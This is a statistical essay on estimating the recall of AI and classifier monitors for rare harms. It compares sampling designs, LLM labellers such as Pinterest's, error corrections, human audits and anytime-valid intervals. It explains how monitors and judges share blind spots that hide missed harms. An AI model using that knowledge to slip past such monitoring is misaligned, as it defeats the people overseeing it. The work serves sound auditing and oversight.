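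Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's design samples from every group throughout, because each group's share of the labels depends only on its size. If the groups are score bands, this loses nearly all the gain from using bands, as proportional allocation did in the earlier example. Grouping messages by language or topic would avoid most of this loss, since the auditor could still favour high scores within each group. Low-scoring messages in each group would then have little chance of selection, so the auditor would still need some uniform sampling.

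An auditor can also let the data determine how much uniform sampling to use. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) shows that sampling by a model's uncertainty can be less precise than uniform sampling when the uncertainty scores are poor. Its method estimates how good the scores are and moves the sampling probabilities closer to uniform when they are worse. An auditor who uses this method for rare harms still needs a minimum share of uniform sampling, because the early labels may contain too few missed harms to show that the scores are poor.

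### Testing the guarantee as well as the average error

More recent work has started to check coverage. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) reports adaptive intervals that reach their target coverage with fewer labels than existing methods, but for a model's average loss rather than its recall.

The most direct test of recall comes from Marchant, Borovica-Gajic, Rubinstein and colleagues (November 2026, *ACTIS*). They studied a system in which a cheap model scores every item and an expensive one labels the uncertain cases. The method uses a sample of the expensive model's labels to choose score cutoffs that should meet targets for both precision and recall. It sets the sampling odds from the scores before any labelling, so only the cutoffs and the stopping point depend on the labels. Its statistical tests are designed to allow for repeated looks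 at the data.

The researchers ran 1,000 trials of each scenario on 42 benchmarks, with prevalence from 0.1% to 87%. When they allowed a 5% chance of failure, at most 4.3% of trials failed in any scenario. A trial failed if either precision or recall missed its target, so recall alone missed its target no more often than that. LOTUS, an earlier tool that also came with a statistical guarantee, clearly exceeded the permitted failure rate on 38 of the 42 benchmarks when the targets were 95%.

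The result depended on safeguards against lucky early samples, without which the failure rate reached 23%. When harms are rare, the first few sampled may all be caught at the chosen cutoff, which makes the calculated variance zero. One safeguard applies an exact binomial test to the number of misses, similar to the test that requires 14 out of 14 harms.

The paper's sampling formula would almost never select items that the cheap model scores at zero, so the method raises very low scores to a tenth of the average score and draws 40% of the sample uniformly. Even so, meeting the 95% targets on a collection of 50,000 images with 0.1% prevalence required labels for 19.6% of the images, or about 9,800, including those that the system sent to the expensive model after choosing its cutoffs. With uniform sampling alone, the method had to label every image.

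On 38 of the 42 benchmarks, the researchers treated a language model's answers as the truth. On those benchmarks, the guarantee is that the system will find most of what that model would call a match. If the model misses a kind of harm that a person would recognise, the measured recall will not fall.

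## Pinterest and the auditing of language-model judges

A language model can do much of the labelling that people did in the earlier audits. Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has used one to label a fresh sample of its content every day for more than a year. A model can label far more items than people can, which helps when harms are rare. But it makes mistakes, and some may be the same ones the detector makes. Here, "labeller" means the model that labels the sample, and "detector" still means the system whose recall the auditor wants to know.

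### Pinterest's daily sample

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. It measures the share of each day's views that went to content breaking a given policy. Every item viewed that day gets a sampling weight:

weight = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The score comes from safety models that Pinterest already runs. In production ν and γ are both 1, so an item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views times its score. The small constant ε gives items with very low scores some chance of selection, and an item without a score gets a typical one, such as the day's median. The score affects only selection. The estimate weights each item by the inverse of its sampling probability, as YouTube's does.

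Users may view tens of millions of items in a day, so the program picks its sample in a single pass. For each item, it draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −log(U)/weight. It keeps the m items with the smallest results, which tend to be those with large weights.

The labeller then reads each sampled item with a description of the policy and returns a verdict with a short reason. Each label costs about 95% less than one from a human reviewer. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy, enough to detect a week-to-week change of about 5% to 6.5%.

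Using the score raised the share of violations in the sample 6.0-fold, 10.8-fold and 11.4-fold in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps the underlying rates confidential. More violations in the sample do not guarantee a better estimate, so Dobi and colleagues also measured interval widths in a simulation. They generated 300,000 items, 0.5% of which broke the policy, and drew repeated samples of 10,000.

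Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, as the share of violations in the sample rose from 0.5% to 1.9%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1.

Benign items cause most of that damage. Pinterest's estimate divides the weighted violating views by the weighted views of the whole sample. At γ = 4, low-scoring items are almost never selected, and the few that are have very large weights, which distort the denominator. An auditor who knows the total number of views, or of unflagged items, can divide by that total instead. With the simulation's published settings, the interval at γ = 4 would then be less than half as wide as the interval at γ = 1.

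That result depends on the invented scores, which put almost no violations near the bottom of the range. A violation with a score of 0.1 would count about twice its natural weight at γ = 1, but about 116 times at γ = 4. Dobi and colleagues advise using the smallest γ that finds enough violations, which is still sound advice for an auditor looking for harms that the scores miss.

Before Pinterest launches a measurement, it compares the language-model labeller's results with the majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, people check the labeller by labelling a random part of the daily sample it labels, and experts maintain a separate test set. The paper does not give the number of items people check each day.

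Pinterest uses the system to measure prevalence. To estimate recall from the same sample, it would also have to record whether the detector flagged each item.

### How false positives swamp a rare harm

Let θ be the true rate of harm. Let r be the labeller's hit rate, the share of truly harmful items that it labels harmful, and let f be its false positive rate, the share of benign items that it labels harmful. The measured rate is then

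measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose 0.1% of items are harmful, and the labeller flags 90% of harmful items and 0.1% of benign ones. Real harms then contribute 0.09% to the measured rate and false positives contribute almost 0.1%, for a total of 0.19%, nearly double the true rate.

Missed harms distort the measured rate less than false positives do, because misses can lower it by at most the true rate, while false positives can raise it by many times that amount. If the hit rate fell from 90% to 50%, the measured rate would be 0.15%, still above the true rate. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives. When the measured rate jumps, it reruns the labeller on the same items and sends the positives that most affect the estimate to experts before accepting the change as real.

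In an audit of recall, most of a labeller's false positives count as missed harms, as in the TREC section. With this labeller, apparent recall in the 10-million-message example would be 49% instead of 60%.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the auditor knows both error rates, solving the equation above for θ removes the bias:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to rapid HIV tests given to 225 pregnant people in East Africa. Twelve tests (5.3%) were positive. In a separate study, the test detected 94.1% of infections and gave a false positive to one of 32 people without HIV (3.1%). The corrected prevalence is 2.4%.

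The standard error of that figure is 3.7 percentage points, so a 95% interval would run from below zero to almost 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate, because the separate study included few people without HIV. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the normal-approximation interval that Rogan and Gladen proposed also performs poorly.

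When a harm is rare, the false positive rate, f, is much harder to estimate precisely enough. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, which is 0.01% for a measured rate of 0.1%. By the rule of three, showing that f is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 benign items with no false positives.

In a smaller audit, people reread a random sample of only the items that the labeller marked harmful. If the measured rate is 0.19% and people reject 53% of those items, false positives make up about 0.1% of everything labelled. Around 400 rereadings would be enough to estimate the 53% to within 5 percentage points. They would not help estimate r, because the harms that the labeller missed are among the items it marked benign.

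The error rates must also come from the population being audited. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's experts build a test set with roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items and many borderline cases. In one such test, a majority vote of three language models had a false positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer's, so the reviewer's rate was at least 2.7%. On ordinary content with 0.1% prevalence, that rate would produce about 27 false alarms for every real harm. An auditor can use a hard test set to compare labellers but cannot put its error rates into the formula, which is why Pinterest estimates the formula's error rates from the daily sample.

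*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows that borrowed error rates can fail badly for language models that judge whether AI agents completed a task. In an earlier analysis of public data, three such judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes when the record of the agent's actions was short, but only 18% to 48% when it was long. Agents that produce long records therefore need a different correction from those that produce short ones. In a simulation of four agents, a single correction for all of them was off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs.

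For a rare harm, even a small error in the assumed false positive rate can distort the recall estimate. Suppose the auditor of the 10 million messages uses a false positive rate of 0.1% when the labeller's true rate on unflagged messages is 0.15%. The corrected estimate of missed harms is then about 25,500 instead of 20,000, and recall appears to be 54%.

### When missed harms cancel out of recall

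The labeller's misses can bias recall in either direction or have no effect on it. Leave false positives aside for the moment. Let H₁ be the number of harms the detector flagged and H₀ the number it missed, and let r₁ and r₀ be the labeller's hit rates on each. Apparent recall is

r₁H₁ / (r₁H₁ + r₀H₀)

If the two hit rates are equal, they cancel, and even a labeller that misses half of all harms gives the correct recall. If the labeller tends to miss the same harms as the detector, r₀ is lower than r₁, so apparent recall is too high. The table shows this for the 10 million messages, where true recall is 60%.

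| Hit rate on flagged harms | Hit rate on missed harms | Flagged harms found | Missed harms found | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 30,000 | 20,000 | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 15,000 | 10,000 | 60% |
| 90% | 45% | 27,000 | 9,000 | 75% |
| 90% | 9% | 27,000 | 1,800 | 94% |

The last two rows are plausible when both systems are language models that follow the same written policy. If neither recognises a new slang term for a drug, every message that uses it is missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

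Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate typhoid tests, because the standard blood test detects only about half of cases. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives a hypothetical example of a new test that detects 80% of cases. Out of 100 infected patients, the blood test finds 50. If the two tests' misses are unrelated, the new test detects 40 of those 50, so its apparent recall matches its true recall of 80%. If the tests tend to miss the same patients, the new test might detect 48 of the 50, for an apparent recall of 96%.

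An auditor who does not know how much the errors overlap can calculate a range. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculates one for medical models by assuming that the model and the labeller agree as much as possible, and then as little as possible. In the message example, using a labeller that finds 80% of all harms with no false positives could produce a recall estimate anywhere from 50% to 75%.

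False positives in the reference labels can also distort apparent recall. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier that correctly classifies 80% of harmful cases and 80% of benign ones. Suppose the reference labels are correct for 90% of each group, and 10% of cases are harmful. If the classifier's errors are independent of the labelling errors, Foody's formula gives an apparent recall of only 50%, because half of the cases labelled harmful are really benign. If every labelling error falls on a case the classifier also gets wrong, apparent recall is 94%.

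The two problems can also offset each other. If the labeller in the third row of the table, which inflates estimated recall to 75%, also had a false positive rate of 0.1%, the estimate would fall to 59%. That is almost exactly right, even though more than half of the "missed harms" it reported would be benign and it would have overlooked 11,000 real ones.

*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several standard corrections and found that all performed poorly when the test and the reference tended to make the same mistakes. Adding labellers does not necessarily help either. Tian and colleagues point out that labellers who agree closely but have low accuracy share a misunderstanding of the policy. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, estimates from three judges with no human labels had an average error of 0.9 percentage points when the judges'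 mistakes were nearly independent, rising to 3.4 points as the judges made more of the same mistakes. A random human audit of 10% of the cases kept the error at 1 point or less.

### Correcting the labeller with a random human audit

A random human audit can correct the labeller without any assumption about how its errors arise. The labeller gives every item a prediction m, which can be a verdict (0 or 1) or a probability. Each item also has a known chance π of going to a person. The audit then gives every item a corrected value:

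- If no person reads the item, its value is m.
- If a person reads it and gives the verdict Y, its value is m + (Y − m)/π.

The average of these values estimates the true rate of harm. Suppose the labeller calls 1,000 items benign, ten of them are harmful, and people read a random one in ten. On average they find one of the ten harms, and its corrected value is 10. An item wrongly labelled harmful has a corrected value of 1 if nobody reads it and −9 if someone does. At the same one in ten sampling rate, this averages to zero, the correct value for a benign item.

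The weighted human-minus-model differences cancel the labeller's errors on average, so a poor labeller widens the interval but does not bias the estimate, even if it misses every harm the detector misses. This holds only if the auditor chooses items at random with known probabilities and the human verdicts are correct.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human labels this saves. A model rates all N items, and people rate a random share π of them. Let n* be the number of human ratings that would give the same precision without the model. Then

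1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (1 − R²) × (1 − π)/π]

R² is the squared correlation between the model's predictions and the human ratings. It is 0 if the model is useless and 1 if it predicts the ratings perfectly. In Kim's example, R² is 0.7 and the target is the precision of 200 human ratings. With 2,000 model ratings, 65 human ratings are enough. More model ratings would help very little, because at least n*(1 − R²) human ratings are always needed, which is 60 here.

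Kim also lets the share of items that people read vary between groups. In one example, the model predicts human ratings well in one group of 500 items (R² of 0.8) and poorly in another (0.3). The design that needs the fewest human ratings uses 33 in the first group and 61 in the second. A design that samples the first group more heavily needs 195 for the same precision. Compared with sampling both groups at the same rate, the best design needs up to 12.9% fewer human ratings when the model's quality differs greatly between groups, and about 2% fewer when it differs moderately.

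These examples concern average ratings. For rare harms, even an accurate labeller can have a low R². If 0.2% of items are harmful, a labeller with a 90% hit rate and a 0.1% false positive rate has an R² of about 0.58. If its false positive rate is 1%, its R² is about 0.14, so it can save at most 14% of the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulates these methods with far worse judges, which mislabel 20% to 40% of each class. At 0.2% prevalence, even the best of them would have an R² below 0.01.

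### When a judge costs more labels than it saves

Instead of correcting individual items, an auditor can use human labels to measure the labeller's error rates and then apply the Rogan–Gladen formula. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked when this takes fewer human labels than having people check a random sample directly. If the labeller's own work is free and unlimited, the ratio of labels needed without the labeller to labels needed with it is

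θ(1 − θ)(r − f)² / [θ√(r(1 − r)) + (1 − θ)√(f(1 − f))]²

The labeller saves human work only if this ratio is above 1. Choi and colleagues tested it on answers to exam questions. Eight AI models each judged the other seven, giving 56 pairs. On 8,000 text questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, only six pairs had a ratio above 1, and the highest was 1.45. On 1,000 questions with images from MMMU-Pro, no pair had a ratio above 1.

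A judge's accuracy was a poor measure of its usefulness. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time, but the ratio was 0.25, meaning that using it would take four times as many human labels as checking answers directly. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were correct, so a judge could be accurate by accepting nearly all of them, even if it was not good at spotting the wrong ones.

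The ratio also leaves out the cost of running the judge. When Choi and colleagues included it, the best of the six pairs saved money if a human label cost more than about $0.09, and the worst saved money only if a human label cost more than $21.55. Neither figure includes the cost of finding enough right and wrong answers to calibrate the judge.

These results are about accuracy, but the formula also applies to elusion. If 0.2% of unflagged items are harmful and the labeller has a hit rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the ratio is about 1.6. If the false positive rate is 1% instead, the ratio is 0.16, so calibrating the labeller would take about six times as many human labels as sampling the unflagged items directly.

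### Where to spend the human labels

The labeller saves much more when the auditor uses its verdicts to decide what people read. Suppose the labeller has a hit rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and it labels a random sample of 200,000 unflagged messages from the 10 million. The sample contains about 400 harmful messages. The labeller finds about 361 of them, misses 40 and wrongly labels 200 benign messages as harmful. As before, people can read 2,000 unflagged messages and 400 flagged ones.

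| Unflagged messages that people read | Margin on recall |
|---|---|
| 2,000 at random, with no labeller | ±24 points |
| 2,000 at random, to correct the labeller's verdicts | ±18 points |
| All 561 that the labeller called harmful, and 1,439 at random from the rest | ±9 points |

The third design removes every false positive, and the remaining uncertainty comes from harms that both the detector and the labeller missed. The Neyman allocation would move about 390 more human labels to the messages the labeller called benign and narrow the margin to about ±8 points.

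As in the earlier designs, the normal margin is suitable only for planning. There is a 75% chance that the 1,439 messages include no harms. If they include none, estimated recall is about 62%, but by the rule of three as many as 416 harms could remain among the 199,439 messages that the labeller called benign. Scaling that number up to all the unflagged messages would put recall as low as 44%. The labeller finds 90% of the harms, but the audit has too few human labels on its negatives to establish this.

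Those labels are also the only protection against blind spots that the labeller shares with the detector. Suppose the labeller finds 45% of the harms that the detector missed. If people check only the labeller's positives, estimated recall is 77%. If they also read about 1,600 of its negatives, they have an 83% chance of finding at least one harm, and each one adds about 6,000 to the estimated number of missed harms. The resulting estimate is imprecise but right on average, and the auditor can see from it that the labeller is missing a lot.

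### Intervals that stay valid under continuous checking

Teams that run such an audit often look at the results every day and stop when the interval seems narrow enough. As with repeated tests against a recall target, each look adds to the risk that random variation will mislead them. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 cases, computing a new interval after every case. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true success rate at every look in only 53.5% of the audits.

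A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however often people look. The construction resembles a betting game with one gambler for each possible value of the average. Each gambler starts with $1 and bets on whether the next corrected value will be higher or lower than their assigned value. If the assigned value is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. At any moment, the interval consists of the values whose gamblers have not yet reached $20. In the simulation, every interval in the sequence contained the true rate in 99.5% of the audits.

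The trade-off is a wider interval. If the audit uses ten evenly spaced bet sizes and finds no harm in n human labels, its ceiling on the rate of harm is about 5/n, compared with about 3.7/n for an ordinary two-sided interval. The size of the bets also depends on how often people read the least suspicious items. If they read one in 100 of these, a single verdict can have a corrected value of about 100, and the gambler must stake less than 1% of the money each time to avoid ruin.

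Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) combine a confidence sequence with adaptive sampling in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*. Three cheap language models judge every item. A program uses the human labels collected so far to estimate how uncertain the next human verdict is, and raises the chance that a human reads the item in proportion to that uncertainty. Every item has at least a minimum chance of being read.

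They tested the method on three collections with existing human labels. The table shows the average number of human labels needed for an interval 10 percentage points wide.

| Quantity estimated | True value | Gao and colleagues | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a model's preferences between chatbot answers match people's | 62% | 870 | 1,100 |
| Average political leaning of news articles (0 = left, 1 = right) | 0.52 | 483 | 566 |
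| Share of news headlines that are misinformation | 55% | 616 | 742 |

In simulations, sending people the items on which the three models disagreed worked markedly worse than choosing items at random. Those items may not be the ones on which the human verdict is hard to predict, and selecting by disagreement misses any mistake that all three models make.

Gao and colleagues tested that kind of mistake in simulated data. They made all three judges fail together on about 8% of the items by reversing how their scores responded to a hidden factor that influenced the human verdict. The intervals still contained the true value at least 95% of the time, and the method still needed fewer human labels than competing methods. The method's validity depends on randomly choosing which items people read, not on the judges' accuracy.

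This result is encouraging, but the simulation posed a much easier problem than finding rare harms. Half of the 10,000 simulated items were positive, and people labeled about 2,000 of them. A random sample of that size would have included about 160 of the items where the judges failed. If 0.2% of unflagged messages are harmful, a random sample of 2,000 would include only about four harmful ones. The guarantee would still hold, but the interval could be too wide to be useful.

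### From averages to recall

None of these experiments estimated the recall of a rare-harm detector. Kim's examples concern average ratings, Choi and colleagues measured accuracy, and Ameur and colleagues estimated success rates. Gao and colleagues estimated averages of around one half, and Pinterest measures prevalence.

The auditor can also estimate recall from the corrected values by dividing their total for the flagged items by their total for all items. Each total is right on average, but the ratio has the skew described in the TREC section.

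The simplest way to get an interval that stays valid under continuous checking is to run separate 97.5% confidence sequences for the flagged and unflagged items. If the flagged items contain between 28,000 and 32,000 harms and the unflagged items between 14,000 and 31,000, recall is between 28,000/59,000 and 32,000/46,000, or 47% to 70%. The chance that either sequence ever excludes the true count is at most 5%.

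A more direct method tests each possible value of recall, R. Let F be 1 for a flagged item and 0 for an unflagged one. At the true recall, the average of Y × (F − R) over all items is zero, because the contributions from flagged and missed harms cancel. An auditor can apply the same human correction and betting game to this quantity, and keep every R for which the average could be zero. This usually gives a narrower interval than combining two separate ones, but auditors should simulate it at realistic harm rates before relying on it.

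Estimating recall also changes which labeller errors matter. Kim's formula uses R² from a pilot study, and a pilot that covers all messages can be misleading. Suppose a labeller with no false positives finds 99% of the harms that the detector flagged but only 45% of those it missed. When harm is rare, this labeller's R² is about equal to the share of harms it finds, which is 0.77 across all messages but only 0.45 among the unflagged ones. Nearly all the uncertainty in recall comes from the unflagged messages, so the auditor should use 0.45 for planning.

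## One audit of a million conversations under four designs

The sampling designs are easiest to compare on an invented population where the true recall is known. Suppose a language-model judge reads 1,000,000 chatbot conversations and flags 2,000 of them.

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Unflagged | 800 | 997,200 | 998,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

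Recall and precision are both 1,200 out of 2,000, or 60%. Prevalence is 0.2%, and elusion is about 0.08%. The auditor can pay for 3,000 human labels, all assumed correct until the part on label errors below.

### A simple sample of everything

The auditor draws 3,000 conversations at random from the whole million. At a prevalence of 0.2%, the sample contains six harms on average. If it contains exactly six and the judge flagged four of them, estimated recall is 4/6, or 67%.

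Every harm had the same chance of selection, so the auditor can use the exact binomial interval, which runs from 22% to 96%. If recall were 22%, a sample of six harms would include four or more flagged ones only 2.5% of the time. If recall were 96%, it would include four or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The auditor has learned little about precision either, because only about six of the 3,000 conversations were flagged.

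A real audit of this kind also found six harms. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the paper's six authors work. Clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from 20,000, without seeing a language-model judge's verdicts. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the judge had flagged all six. The exact interval for the judge's recall is 54% to 100%.

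Ash had offered crisis resources in all six, so the rule of three puts the rate of conversations in which it failed to do so below 0.5%. But only about 1% of conversations involved these risks at all, so across 20,000 conversations there could still have been as many as 100 failures among roughly 200 people at risk. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that rare failures may lie below the sample's "detection floor".

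They also give a much lower estimate of 3 to 5.5 failures by dividing the three failures found among flagged conversations by the judge's recall. This assumes that Ash fails no more often in the conversations the judge misses than in those it flags. I expect it fails more often in the missed ones, because a subtle disclosure is harder for both systems to recognise.

### Separate samples of flagged and unflagged conversations

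The auditor now labels 500 flagged and 2,500 unflagged conversations. The flagged sample contains about 300 harms, so the estimated precision is 60% ± 4 points, or about 1,200 flagged harms. The unflagged sample contains two harms on average. Each represents 998,000/2,500, or about 399, unflagged conversations, so two give an estimate of 798 missed harms and a recall of 60%.

The auditor can treat the number of misses found as a Poisson count, the usual model for rare events. The binomial interval does not apply here because the two groups have different sampling rates. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives exact 95% limits of 0.2422 and 7.2247 for a count of two. Multiplying these limits by 399 gives 97 and 2,884 missed harms. If the auditor treats the 1,200 flagged harms as known, recall lies between 1,200/4,084 and 1,200/1,297, or 29%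 to 93%. Uncertainty in precision would widen this range by only about a percentage point.

The same steps give the other possible results:

| Misses found | Chance | Estimated recall | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 100% | 45% to 100% |
| 1 | 27% | 75% | 35% to 99% |
| 2 | 27% | 60% | 29% to 93% |
| 3 | 18% | 50% | 26% to 83% |
| 4 | 9% | 43% | 23% to 73% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 38% or less | – |

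The simple sample is slightly better for finding misses. About 2,994 of its labels go to unflagged conversations, so the auditor finds 2.4 misses on average and has a 9% chance of finding none. The advantage of using two samples is a good estimate of precision.

In the 13% of audits that find no misses, the auditor should report an upper limit on missed harms instead of 100% recall. *SignalCount* (2026) describes software that estimates how many records match a description. When a sample contains no match, the software returns zero with an upper limit. The limit is based on 2.303/n, the match rate at which a sample of n records still has a 10% chance of containing no match. For 2,500 clean labels, that gives a limit of 919 missed harms. But the software never sets the limit below 1%, which here would be 9,980 missed harms, more than 12 times the true number. An audit of a rare harm should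 use 2.303/n without the 1% minimum.

### Three score bands

A second classifier now sorts the unflagged conversations into three bands. The auditor keeps 500 labels for flagged conversations and divides the other 2,500 among the bands in proportion to each band's size times its standard deviation (Neyman allocation).

| Band | Conversations | Missed harms | Rate | Size × standard deviation | Labels | Harms found on average | Each one adds |
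|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,000 | 560 | 7% | 2,041 | 356 | 24.9 | 22 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 160 | 0.18% | 3,791 | 662 | 1.2 | 136 |
| Low | 900,000 | 80 | 0.009% | 8,485 | 1,482 | 0.13 | 607 |

The high band, for example, gets 2,500 × 2,041/14,317 labels, where 14,317 is the sum of the fifth column. The standard error of the number of missed harms is that sum divided by the square root of the number of labels:

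14,317 / √2,500 ≈ 286

Without bands it is

998,000 × √(0.0008016 × 0.9991984 / 2,500) ≈ 565

A random sample would need labels for about 9,700 unflagged conversations to do as well as the bands. The calculation makes the bands look better than they would in practice, because a real auditor would not know the rates in advance.

A typical sample contains 25 harms from the high band, one from the middle and none from the low. This gives an estimate of 562 + 136 + 0 = 698 missed harms and an estimated recall of 63%. The sample has an 88% chance of containing no harm from the low band, in which case the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 3/1,482 × 900,000, or about 1,820 missed harms there. Adding the true 720 in the other two bands gives a recall of 1,200/3,740, or 32%. Finding a single harm in the low band would have raised the estimate of missed harms by 607 and lowered estimated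 recall from 63% to 48%.

Stamatis and colleagues also checked 318 conversations that the judge had flagged in only one or two of its four runs. They found no failures to offer crisis resources and put the upper limit on the failure rate for this group at 0.94%. That limit does not apply to the 9,424 conversations from the same month that the judge never flagged.

### A smaller standard error and a stronger guarantee

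The standard error measures how much the estimate varies between samples. A guarantee limits how often an auditor's stated bound will be wrong, wherever the missed harms are. In this audit, using bands halves the standard error but does not improve the guarantee.

The 95% floors calculated from each design's typical result show this. A 95% floor is a value that should lie above the true recall in at most 5% of audits. The normal floor uses the standard error calculated from the sample, which an exact floor does not rely on.

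| Method | Two samples, two misses found | Three bands, with 25, 1 and 0 found |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 41% | 55% |
| Exact | 32% | 29% or 23% |

*Inference about binary populations from stratified samples*, a statistics course chapter, explains the methods behind the two exact figures for bands. Wright's method calculates an upper limit for each band and adds the limits. All three must hold at once with 95% confidence, so each needs 98.3% confidence (0.95 to the power 1/3). The limits are about 840, 820 and 2,470 missed harms, which puts the floor on recall at 23%.

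Wendell and Schmee's method instead considers every way of spreading a given number of missed harms across the bands. It rejects that number only if an estimate as low as the observed one would be unlikely however the harms are spread. This allows up to about 2,900 missed harms, or a recall as low as 29%. The search becomes impractical with more than about three bands.

An auditor who has promised a regulator 95% confidence cannot get it from the normal formula. Over repeated samples from this population, the normal 95% interval for missed harms contains the true count of 800 about 86% of the time with two samples and about 82% with bands. Exact floors are cautious, though, and the tighter interval may well be closer to the truth if the second classifier is good.

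*CleanScore* (2026) found smaller coverage shortfalls in simulated audits of AI benchmarks. Normal intervals had 91% coverage in the worst case, a sample of 50 items from a sparse population of 1,000. In three designs with very unequal groups, coverage was 94% to 95%. The paper's conservative interval had at least 99% coverage in every simple random sampling test. *CleanScore* recommends reporting both intervals, with the normal one as a secondary measure of precision. This advice suits rare harms even better, because a sample of the low band here usually contains no harm.

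With enough labels, the normal formula would be safe to use. Ashley, Lee and Barden's *Confidence Intervals for Proportion Estimates in Complex Samples for Performance Audits* reproduces a table by the statistician William Cochran, in which the formula needs about 80 observed cases when the rate is extremely low. Finding 80 misses in a random sample of unflagged conversations would take about 100,000 labels. The low band contains only 80 harms, so to find 80 there the auditor would have to label all 900,000 of its conversations.

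Ashley and colleagues, who worked at the US Government Accountability Office, also warn about software that switches to the simple-sample formula when a grouped sample contains no errors. In their simulations, the switch made intervals too narrow when one group had been sampled more heavily than the other. Here, pooling 2,500 clean labels would give a ceiling of about 1,200 missed harms, even though the low band alone could contain 1,820.

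### Labels in proportion to expected harm

An auditor might prefer to divide the 2,500 labels in proportion to the number of harms in each band, which is the band's harm rate times its size. The ratio is 560:160:80, so the bands get 1,750, 500 and 250 labels. The sample then contains 123 missed harms on average, nearly five times as many as with Neyman allocation.

The variance of the estimate is the sum of (size × standard deviation)² / labels over the bands:

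2,041²/1,750 + 3,791²/500 + 8,485²/250 ≈ 2,400 + 28,700 + 288,000 ≈ 319,100

The standard error is 565, the same as with no bands, because the low band, with 250 labels, contributes 90% of the variance. The square-root rule avoids this by moving labels back to that band.

The sample rarely reveals the problem, because in 98% of audits none of the conversations labeled in the low band are harmful. In those audits, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10,800 missed harms in that band, at which recall would be about 9%.

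| Design | Misses found on average | Standard error of missed harms | Normal 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sample | 2.4 | 516 | 91% |
| Two samples | 2.0 | 565 | 86% |
| Bands, Neyman allocation | 26 | 286 | 82% |
| Bands, in proportion to harm | 123 | 565 | 60% |

The normal interval does worst in the design that finds the most harms. With 500 labels in the middle band, the audit has a 41% chance of finding no harm there, and if it finds none in the low band either, the interval almost always ends below 800. Sampling in proportion to harm is still a good way to collect examples of what the judge misses, for instance to retrain it.

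### Adding label errors

If the human reader of the two separate samples wrongly marks one in every 1,000 benign conversations as harmful, the 2,500 unflagged labels include about 2.5 false misses on top of the two real ones. Scaled up, the false misses add 997,200 × 0.001, or about 997, to the 800 real ones. Recall then appears to be 1,200/2,997, or 40%.

| Labels on unflagged conversations | Apparent missed harms | Apparent recall |
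|---|---|---|
| All correct | 800 | 60% |
| 0.1% of benign conversations marked harmful | 1,797 | 40% |
| Half of the missed harms marked benign | 400 | 75% |
| Both errors | 1,397 | 46% |

These figures use the average number of misses each design would estimate. Changing the design does not help. With Neyman allocation, the reader has a 77% chance of wrongly marking at least one low-band conversation as harmful, and each such mistake adds 607 to the estimated number of misses.

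The reader's false positive rate would have to be below about 0.018%, or one in 5,500, to keep false misses from lowering estimated recall by more than 5 points. To show this by the rule of three, the reader would have to label about 16,500 benign conversations without a mistake, far more than the whole audit contains. Having a second person reread the four or five unflagged conversations marked harmful takes much less work, though it cannot find harms the first reader overlooked.

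### Choosing between the designs

| Design | What it estimates well | What it cannot rule out | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sample | Prevalence, to within a factor of about three | Recall of 22% or 96%, after finding four of six harms flagged | Random selection and correct labels |
| Two samples | Precision, to within 4 points | Recall of 29% or 93%, after finding two misses | The same, plus known group sizes |
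| Bands, Neyman allocation | Misses that the second classifier scores highly | About 1,820 misses in a clean low band | The same, plus roughly correct guesses of each band's harm rate for the gain in precision |
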